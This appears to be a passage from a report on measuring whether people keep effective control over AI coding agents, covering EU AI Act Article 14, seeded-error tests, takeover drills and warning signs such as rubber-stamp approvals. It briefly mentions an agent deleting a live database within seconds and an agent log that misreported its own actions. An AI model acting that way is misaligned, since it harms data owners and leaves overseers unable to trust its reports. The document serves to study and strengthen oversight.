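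A team should also use its slow response times, not its average. Someone who usually responds within five minutes but takes an hour at lunchtime can't be relied on to stop a harm that takes 30 minutes to occur. Even with enough time, the person has to notice the problem, and the earlier experiments on approvals give plenty of reason to doubt that they will.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

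- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organizations using such systems must give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

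Article 14 sets a modest duty on automation bias, requiring only that people can stay aware of the tendency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law names this bias but no other psychological problem, and they note that Article 14 doesn't mention understanding a system's inputs. The article also doesn't define how effective oversight has to be, so standards bodies and courts will have to settle much of this.

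Requiring effective oversight is more demanding than requiring a person to be present. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux point out that a person who approves everything could satisfy that wording without providing any real protection.

Article 14's duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be in either group, so the invented team would probably have no duty under Article 14 even after those dates.

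### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could become moral crumple zones, "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who lacks causal power or sufficient knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome, regardless of their job description.

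The operator in the Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description. She would probably have had time to respond if she had been watching the road, but blaming her alone would have obscured Uber's decisions to weaken other safeguards.

People without real control may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If the same is true at work, an organization that gives someone responsibility without control could weaken their motivation to oversee the system well.

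Baum and colleagues separate having to answer for an outcome from deserving blame for it. Whoever sets an agent's terms must be able to explain and justify them, even if they did nothing wrong, because they could have taken precautions earlier. On the invented team, questions about a deleted database would then go to the developer who wrote the Python rule as well as to whoever was at the screen. This seems fairer, but it is harder to apply when several people have built up the permissions over months, since no single person set the terms.

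### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The researcher Ben Green has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. Sterz and colleagues recount that he analysed 41 policy documents and found that they often call for human discretion or limit fully automated decisions. But the evidence suggests that people may be ineffective at supervising AI. If so, a rule that puts a person in charge can make a system look safe enough to use without making it safer. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on human oversight.

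Critics also point to an irony much like Bainbridge's: organizations often adopt AI to improve on people's decisions and then rely on the same people to catch its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite cases in which people caught errors by automated systems, and research in which practice with faulty outputs helped people detect later ones. They also describe systems that produce a short list of answers that very likely includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a list. Sterz and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to define effective oversight more clearly rather than give up on it.

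They also read Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, so an overseer who cannot reduce risk would not satisfy it. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that if people cannot properly oversee a high-risk agent, nobody should deploy it yet. They leave open whether deploying it would break the law.

These replies answer Green's objection only if somebody enforces the standard. If a company can comply by adding a prompt and a training course, the rule will do what he fears. Gaube and colleagues suggest measuring oversight more strictly, by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Green and his critics could both accept this because it requires evidence of results. They would still disagree about what to do while that evidence is missing. Green's position implies that people should not count as a safeguard until someone has shown they can be one, which is the safer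 assumption when harm is irreversible.

### When the invented team loses control

Whether human oversight exists only in name depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the agent runs a Python command that permanently deletes live data in nine seconds. In the table, we assume that the developer reads every prompt carefully, understands it and means well.

| Condition | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
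|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power, control, timely intervention | Yes | No | No | No |
| Epistemic access, observation | Yes | Too late | Too late | No |
| Knowledge, tracing | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Self-control | Yes | Yes | Under strain | Under strain |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | Depends on the agent alone | Depends on the agent alone | Depends on the agent alone |
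| Approval is a necessary step | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person can correct the process in time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers for months 1 and 2 are the same because Python commands still need approval, although a badly written test could also delete data in month 2. For Sterz and colleagues and for Passi and Singh, control becomes nominal in month 3, when the agent stops waiting for an answer. Baum and Laux would agree, because the developer is no longer a gate and can't react fast enough to be a switch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably agree too, but for a different reason. A developer added the rule during another task, so it is doubtful that anyone both understood what it permitted and accepted responsibility for it.

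Watching the agent in month 4 helps with mistakes that take several minutes to unfold, but it does not restore control over this command. The stop button is present every month, so a checklist based only on that part of Article 14 would not show the change. The team's awareness of automation bias is unknown throughout.

If the developer approves prompts without reading them, control is already nominal in month 1 by the accounts of Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh, and Baum and Laux. The timing condition would still be met, since the agent waits as long as necessary. Approving prompts unread is realistic, given that most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

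A defect in the code is different because it does no harm until a person accepts the finished change. There is enough time to catch it in every month, and the accounts disagree only in month 6. Passi and Singh would be the most likely to call the oversight nominal, because they expect overseers to see the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its results. Sterz and colleagues would ask whether the developer can still understand five agents' changes well enough to recognize a risk. For Baum and Laux, the developer's acceptance is a necessary step throughout, but it counts as oversight only while the developer is prepared to reject a bad change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find meaningful control if the agents respond to the team's reasons and the reviewer understands the agents' weaknesses and accepts responsibility for what they produce.

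## How can effective human control be tested?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist asks whether overseers have had training and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system while researchers record whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. Checklists require few resources but may approve oversight that doesn't work, because they can confirm that a stop button exists but not that anyone would press it in time. Tests give better evidence, but they need people who know how to run studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper suggests testing where a checklist leaves doubt. There will usually be doubt when an agent can do irreversible harm.

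No single test covers every part of effective human control. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can reduce harm: people take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or rely on it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The tests below mostly cover the first two.

| Test | What the team does | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | Plants harmless errors among normal work | Share of errors rejected and share of good work rejected |
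| Marginal contribution | Has people and automated checks judge the same harmful actions separately | Share that only the person stopped |
| Time to intervene | Stages a mistake and times the response | Share stopped before the harm would be irreversible |
| Takeover drill | Switches the agent off and has a person finish or repair the work | Share of successful recoveries, and how long they took |
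| Awareness questions | Pauses the work and asks what the agent is doing | Share of correct answers, corrected for guessing |

### Hits and false alarms

In a seeded test, testers plant a harmless error to see whether the overseer catches it. The hit rate is the share of planted errors the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good work they reject. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but is no use as a safeguard, because the team would soon have to ignore them.

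Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons an overseer may miss many errors. One is low sensitivity, or trouble telling errors from good work. The other is response bias, or how readily the overseer reports an error when they see some evidence of one. The task, the system and the person can each affect both.

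The standard formulas use z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(15%) is about −1.04 and z(3%) is about −1.88.

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the overseer rejects errors and good work equally often. A higher c means they need more evidence before they object. Suppose the invented team plants 60 defects among 300 sound code changes in month 6, and the developer rejects 9 of the defects and 9 of the sound changes. The hit rate is 15%, the false-alarm rate is 3%, and d′ is −1.04 + 1.88, or about 0.8. This table compares that developer with three others:

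| Developer | Defects rejected | Sound changes rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely objects | 15% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Often objects | 66% | 34% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Has a better eye | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | Strongly negative |

The second developer catches over four times as many defects as the first but is no better at telling defects from sound work. The third catches fewer than the second but is much better at telling the two apart.

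In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Together, the models rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations. But as the account of how the assistant reached its answer became more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A test that counted only caught errors would have given that model a nearly perfect score. Because the overseers were AI models, the result is a reason for caution about that measure, not evidence of how people behave.

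People's thresholds can also shift without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of words, some with an AI's help. Accuracy was similar in every group, but those who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Word puzzles are very different from code review, but the experiment is a good reason to report sensitivity and bias separately.

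The distinction also affects how to read Anthropic's finding that its testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If their false-alarm rate also fell, from 4% to 0.7%, d′ would have stayed at 0.8, and the testers would only have become less willing to block commands. If the false-alarm rate didn't change, they would have become worse at recognizing danger. Anthropic didn't publish that rate, so either is possible.

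Small tests often produce a hit or false-alarm rate of 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

The team must also agree on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can count hits in detecting unfairness until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The same problem arises when an agent deletes old log files without asking, which one developer might consider helpful and another a serious mistake.

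### How many planted errors are enough?

Catching 9 defects out of 60 gives a hit rate of 15%, but another 60 defects would probably have given a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives a 95% range of about 8% to 26%. The test therefore shows that the developer misses most defects, but it can't distinguish a developer who catches one in ten from one who catches one in four.

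Detecting a change takes more tests. Suppose the team wants to know whether its hit rate has fallen from 30% to 15%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

That makes 236 in total. With 60 in each period, the team would have only about an even chance of detecting the fall.

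A developer who saw one planted error each working day would need nearly six months to see 118. Five developers could reach that total together in about five weeks, but the result would describe the group and could hide one person who catches nothing. The formula also assumes the results are independent. Running 60 tests on one tired developer is less informative than spreading 60 across several people and days.

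AI tools also complicate the count. If the developer pastes each change into a second AI model and forwards its verdict, the test measures the model's reviewing ability instead of the developer's. Peh and colleagues discuss this problem in tests of how well job candidates work with AI. They suggest trying the easiest strategies, such as copying the AI's answer, on each question before using it. They calculate that a question the AI passes alone half the time gives only a third as much information about a candidate whose ability matches the question's difficulty as one the AI never passes alone. The team could first run its planted errors through its AI reviewer and set aside those the AI catches unaided. It would have to repeat this check whenever the model changed.

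### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. The security officer decides whether to flag the bag and then gets feedback. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, an officer whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

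In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied threat image projection at a European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted threats. They asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 images, which included extra images of threats that had been missed. After the researchers corrected for this, 34% of the images appeared unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw or because no attacker would put a weapon there. This was much more common when the system placed a threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%).

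The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers would catch. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. Their study doesn't show whether planted threats help officers catch real ones, which is hard to measure because real threats are rare.

Planting threats also makes them more common. When targets are rare, people miss more of them, as described earlier, and raise fewer false alarms, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This is one reason to use planted threats, which keep officers in the habit of finding something. But a test with many planted errors therefore measures people under easier conditions than their normal work. In the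 invented team's test, one change in six had a planted defect. If real defects are much rarer, the developer probably catches fewer than 15% of them.

US experience suggests that planted images aren't enough on their own. In 2017, covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found deficiencies in officers' performance, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's auditor, the GAO. The detailed results are secret. In 2016, the GAO had recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete results from its planted images and analyse them nationally. Similarly, a company could run seeded tests for years and learn little if nobody compiles the results.

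### What only the person catches

A hit rate measures how well the overseer performs, but a team also needs to know how much the overseer adds to its other safeguards. This marginal contribution is the share of harmful actions that only the overseer stops. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

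Anthropic's August 2026 experiment provides the necessary counts. Testers stopped 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the automated check would have allowed:

marginal contribution = 6 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 0.6%

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%. Without the check, the same people would have contributed 13.6%, because every command they blocked would have been one that nothing else stopped. The figure therefore describes a person within a particular arrangement. It depends on how much the other checks miss and how much of that the person catches:

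11.0% missed by the check × 5.2% of those caught by testers ≈ 0.6%

A reviewer who is good at spotting what the automated check misses can contribute more than one who is better overall but catches the same things as the check. The reviewer's contribution also depends on whether the check is running. If Anthropic's check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. The user then becomes the main safeguard again, possibly late in a long session, when the testers performed worst. A team that removed its reviewers because they added only 0.6% would lose much more than that whenever the automated check was unavailable.

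Measuring this requires the person and the check to judge the same actions without seeing each other's decisions. Ordinary logs are not enough, because in normal use the person never sees what the check has already blocked. The measure also treats all harmful actions alike, even though six catches would be well worth having if they included the only command that could have destroyed the company's backups. It does not count the good work that people wrongly reject, so a team should report the measure alongside the false-alarm rate.

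### Measuring the time to intervene

To test whether someone can stop a wrong action before its harm is irreversible, a team can stage a mistake in a copy of its system, start a timer and record when the developer stops it. The result to report is:

in-time rate = mistakes stopped before the deadline ÷ all staged mistakes

Suppose the team stages 20 mistakes in month 4, each of which would become irreversible after three minutes. The developer stops 9 in time, after an average of one minute, responds to 5 too late, after an average of four minutes, and never notices the other 6. The in-time rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 66% because there are only 20 trials. The average response time is about two minutes, which is within the deadline, but it leaves out the mistakes the developer never noticed and combines the late responses with the faster ones.

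The deadline for stopping a staged mistake has to be realistic. Stopping a mistake that takes three minutes doesn't show that a supervisor could stop one that takes nine seconds, which is how long one agent took to delete a live database. Teams should also stage mistakes at awkward times, such as lunchtime, since a test on a quiet morning measures how fast someone can respond when little else is happening.

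### Practising a takeover

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A takeover drill tests what happens after someone presses the button. The team switches the agent off partway through a task, and a developer has to finish the work or restore service without it. The drill should have two versions, because a person could do well at one and badly at the other. In the first, the agent simply stops, and in the second, it has already made a mistake that the developer must find.

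Drills are expensive, so teams usually have few results. By the calculation Peh and colleagues use for simulated test runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five successes in a row, and showing that it is below 10% takes 29 in a row. Critics raised a similar problem with the nuclear control room study described earlier, which had only eight crews.

The best evidence on how well drills predict performance in a real emergency comes from driving. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were using a handheld device. A person's first drill is therefore a better guide to a real emergency than their fifth, although the later drills may be better training. Announcing a drill also removes most of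 the surprise, and a developer who has stopped other work to wait for it isn't being tested under normal conditions.

### Asking what the agent is doing

Someone can pass a drill by luck or with a well-written recovery guide, so it is also worth measuring how well they follow the agent's work. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this by pausing a simulated task at unpredictable moments and blanking the screens. The participant then answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

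Mitchell and colleagues list what a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of, including its plan, its goals, what it is doing now and what it has already done. Each can become a question:

- Which files has the agent changed since you last looked?
- Why is it running this test?
- Which systems would be affected if the current command failed?
- What will it do next?

If each question has four possible answers, guessing would give 25% on average. The corrected score is (share correct − 25%) ÷ 75%, so a score of 24 out of 40 (60%) becomes 47%.

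The scorer should check answers against the actual state of the system, not the agent's account of it. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. If the scorer had relied on the log, the participant would have seemed well informed. The scorer can check the answer to the question about the next step only after the agent resumes, because an agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one.

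Endsley's 2021 review of studies using SAGAT concluded that it was sensitive to differences in awareness and predicted performance. The review found little support for critics' concerns that SAGAT's pauses disrupt the task and that it tests memory rather than awareness. Endsley developed SAGAT herself, but the 2026 meta-analysis mentioned earlier also linked awareness to performance. Most of this evidence comes from tasks such as flying and driving. A supervisor of five coding agents may reasonably ignore details that a pilot couldn't, so a low score could reflect sensible priorities. Gaube and colleagues still list methods for evaluating oversight among the field's unsolved problems.

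Pausing makes little sense in month 6, when nobody is watching. Peh and colleagues describe an alternative for finished work, in which candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI and then answer questions about it. An answer is right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work is wrong. This distinguishes approving faulty work from not knowing what one has approved. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. A developer who accepts an agent's code without having written it could easily do worse.

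### Side effects of testing people

Seeded tests involve some deception, because they don't work if people know which errors are planted. Anthropic's testers knew only that they were being evaluated. A company can be more open by telling staff that it plants errors, why it does so and who will see the results, without saying when it will plant them. People should learn the outcome soon afterwards. If managers use individual scores to punish developers, they give them a reason to reject anything unusual or to hunt for planted cases. The false-alarm rate would reveal the excessive rejections but not the time spent hunting.

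Every planted error also takes time and attention. If reviewers tire with each request, as Turan's simulation assumes, a large testing programme could make them miss real problems. A planted error can also do harm if a reviewer accepts it and it reaches customers, so the team needs a separate list of planted errors and an automatic step that removes them.

People also learn to recognize tests. According to the TSA's page *Covert Testing*, testers start again with harder methods once officers consistently discover the current ones. Recognizing a test inflates the score. More dangerously, a developer who has learned that strange commands are usually tests may dismiss a real one as another test. The best planted errors are therefore copies of mistakes that agents have made in the team's own projects. Teams should use each one only a few times, because developers talk to one another.

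### Authority and control side by side

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent is allowed to do. A 15% hit rate hardly matters if the agent can only suggest spelling corrections, but it is alarming if the agent can delete customer data. An authority-and-control profile therefore lists the authority people have granted the agent alongside the control they have demonstrated over it.

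Zhu and Cai offer three questions about an agent's authority: what it may change and with whose approval, how long its tasks and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. The invented team's agents use accounts with access to live systems throughout, so the third answer stays the same. The other two answers change, as does the amount of work the agents do before anyone checks it. All test results in this profile are invented.

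| | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: commands that need approval | All | None | None |
| Authority: how long a permission lasts | One command | Until someone withdraws it | Until someone withdraws it |
| Authority: work done before a person looks | None | A few commands | A whole task, by each of five agents |
| Control: planted defects rejected | 18 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
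| Control: sound changes rejected | 9 of 300 | 9 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Control: defects caught by the developer but not by automated tests | 8 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Control: three-minute mistakes stopped in time | Not tested, because the agent waits | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Control: takeover drills completed within an hour | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Control: awareness score, corrected for guessing | 80% | 47% | 20% |

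Authority rises and control falls, but some of these results are much stronger than others. The clearest result is from month 6, when nobody stopped a three-minute mistake in any of the 20 trials, so the true success rate is unlikely to be above 14%. The true fall in planted defects caught could plausibly be much smaller than the measured drop from 30% to 15%, and the fall in successful drills could also be much smaller than measured. Every control measure except the false-alarm rate got worse, but these changes aren't fully independent evidence, because the same few developers produced all of the results and one person's bad month could have affected several rows.

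The team shouldn't add the rows into a single score, because a good awareness score would then make up for an inability to stop anything in time. Someone who can't prevent a disaster has no control over it, however well they understand it. Peh and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their grading by requiring candidates to meet every objective at one level before reaching the next. A team could likewise set a minimum for each control measure and extend an agent's authority only when every measure meets its minimum. No established minimums exist, so the team would have to base them on the harm its agents could do.

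Each profile should also name the model, the permissions and the people it covers. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat such tests, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. A new allow-rule would be another occasion, since it can immediately change what the agents are able to do without changing any control result in the table.

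## Which warning signs show that control is slipping?

A team can run a full set of control tests only occasionally. Between tests, it can look for warning signs in records it already has, such as permission settings, approval logs and review queues. These signs are easy to collect, but each can have a harmless cause, so they are more useful for deciding when to test than for replacing tests.

The table lists the signs roughly in order, from those that can appear early to those that appear late. The third column gives the kind of support for linking each sign to weaker control.

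| Sign | What to count | Support | Innocent explanation | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility without authority to stop the agent | Named overseers who can't stop the agent or undo its work | Argument | A colleague on the same shift can stop it | Ask the overseer to stop a test run |
| Broad allow-rules | Rules that permit almost any command | Field data on how common they are; argument that they weaken control | The agent works in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it | List everything the agent could reach under the rule |
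| Permissions that nobody revokes | Withdrawals as a share of grants; months since the agent last used each permission | Argument | The agent still needs them all | Suspend the oldest ones and see what stops working |
| Review queues that outgrow the reviewers | Age of the oldest waiting item; items per reviewer | Field data | A temporary rush before a release | See whether the queue clears and whether reviews have become thinner |
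| Approvals faster than the text could be read | Approval time compared with length of text | Field data from courts; argument for agents | The reviewer already knows the text | Plant errors among items that people approve quickly |
| A very high approval rate | Share of prompts approved | Field data, but ambiguous | Nearly all prompts are harmless | Measure how many planted dangerous commands and how many harmless ones the reviewer rejects |
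| Detection that falls within a session | Planted errors caught early and late | Experiments | The later errors were harder | Give the same people equally hard errors in random order |
| Overseers who can't say what the agent is doing | Correct answers about its recent work | Experiments in other fields; argument for agents | A teammate knows | Ask the whole team to explain a finished task without AI help |
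| Failed takeover drills | Drills that fail or overrun | Experiments, mostly with students | The drill was unusually hard | Repeat it with a task of known difficulty |
| Fewer interruptions while later-found errors rise | Interruptions per hour of agent work; errors found after acceptance | Argument | The team is looking harder for errors | Inspect a random sample equally closely every month |

The settings data showed that broad allow-rules are very common among Claude Code users, so having one is only weak evidence that a team is losing control. An overseer's lack of authority is easier to establish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions, because otherwise they can approve its work but not intervene. If the named overseer tries to stop a test run and can't, they almost certainly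 lack that authority.

### Approvals faster than anyone could read

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) provides the best field data on hurried approvals, from Utah judges reviewing police requests for search warrants. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), the judges approved 93% of warrants on first submission and took a median of three minutes. They approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

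Speed alone is weak evidence, since some requests are short and familiar. The researchers also compared review time with the length of the affidavit, the sworn statement that supports the request, and found an extremely weak correlation. A judge who reads every affidavit in full should take longer over the long ones, so this is stronger evidence that some weren't fully read. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of Utah's judiciary disagree with the study's conclusions. The correlation also can't show which affidavits went unread or whether reading them would have changed a ruling.

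Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar check for agents, based on whether review time rises as their work becomes more complex. At 240 words a minute, a 20-word command takes 5 seconds to read and a 400-word script takes 100. A developer who approves each in 3 seconds has not read the script, unless they had seen it before.

Counting a reviewer's clicks and keystrokes would be a worse check, because it could make a careful reader look idle. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish the two outcomes.

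### Queues that outgrow their reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged code changes per engineer. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

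The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This is what one would expect if reviewers had passed the utilisation limits described earlier. But the share of changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and these tools may have left people with less to comment on. Comment counts can't distinguish that explanation from inattention, but testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors could.

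Queue length can also be misleading. The company kept up largely by letting changes bypass human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster. A team that watched only its queue might mistake this for an improvement, so it should also track how many changes people review and how closely.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of coping with more code. Interviews suggested that a heavy volume of code may lead people to adopt these tools.

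Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code changes from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, a rate that barely moved between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The review rate fell most clearly, from about 50% to below 30%, among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. Part of that drop reflects a changing mix of projects, since the rate fell only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

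### When nobody can explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent auditor without AI assistance. Different people may answer different questions, but if nobody can explain an important aspect, the team has to pause releases that depend on the work.

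This rule accounts for the innocent explanation that a teammate has the answer. The auditors would also check whether anyone understood the work when they approved it, because a team could otherwise pass by studying its own code the night before the audit. The proposal is untested, so it isn't yet known whether teams that fail such audits have more accidents.

### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

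An attentive reviewer could approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is the rate for real users and the most quoted sign of careless oversight. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only those approves 99%.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
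| Catches every danger and rejects nothing else | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches every danger and turns down some harmless commands | 100 | 200 | 97% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers did | 14 | 286 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Three of these reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous command and another catches almost none. The approval rate can rule out good performance only when there are fewer rejections than dangerous prompts:

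highest possible catch rate = share of prompts rejected ÷ share of prompts that are dangerous

Someone who rejected 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones if 10% of prompts were dangerous, but could catch all of them if only 1% were. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands but gives no figure for the dangerous share.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate. This is better than looking at approvals alone. But it also claims that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says", which is too strong when the record is short. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 100 prompts,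 and a 5% chance in about 300.

Allow-rules make approval rates harder to compare over time. Suppose a new rule removes 8,000 harmless prompts from the example, leaving 2,000 that include all 100 dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer would now approve 95%. A reviewer who still approves 97% rejects only 60 prompts, so misses at least 40 dangerous ones. Before the rule, a reviewer with the same approval rate could have caught all 100.

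An approval rate also doesn't reflect changes made to requests before the final decision. Connecticut Public (2013) reported that FISC, the US court that rules on surveillance applications, approves 99% of wiretap requests. The court replied to critics that its scrutiny had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013. The government also altered or withheld some applications before final submission, often after an indication that a judge would refuse them. Similarly, a developer who corrects an agent's plan may prevent a bad command from reaching an approval prompt, so the approval log would show no rejection.

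### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions, so they evidently don't approve every kind of request automatically. They may read plans more closely, but the gap could have other causes.

Rejecting a plan is often a normal part of writing it. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described going back and forth with agents over plans, asking questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" Once the user has settled the plan, many of the commands that follow should need no objection.

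The percentages also have different denominators. If a task involves one plan and 40 permission prompts, these rates imply an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.2 rejected commands. The user would reject about three times as many commands as plans, even though the rejection rate per prompt is much lower.

The contrast also doesn't show that approving plans is a safer way to supervise. A plan to "clean up the test data" may look sensible and still lead to a command that deletes the wrong database. Developers who assume that the agent followed its plan could easily miss this. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, a team could plant the same harmful step in some plans and some commands, then measure how often people reject it and how often they reject harmless steps.

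### Early signs and late signs

Early warning signs are changes in the conditions that make control possible, such as an agent accumulating permissions, an overseer being unable to stop it, or reviewers having more work than time. These signs can appear before anyone has missed a problem, so they leave time to act, but they often turn out to be false alarms. Later, reviewers catch fewer problems, answer questions about the agent's work poorly, and fail drills. This is stronger evidence because it shows that people have already lost some ability to intervene. The last signs are errors found after work was accepted, changes that had to be reversed, and incidents.

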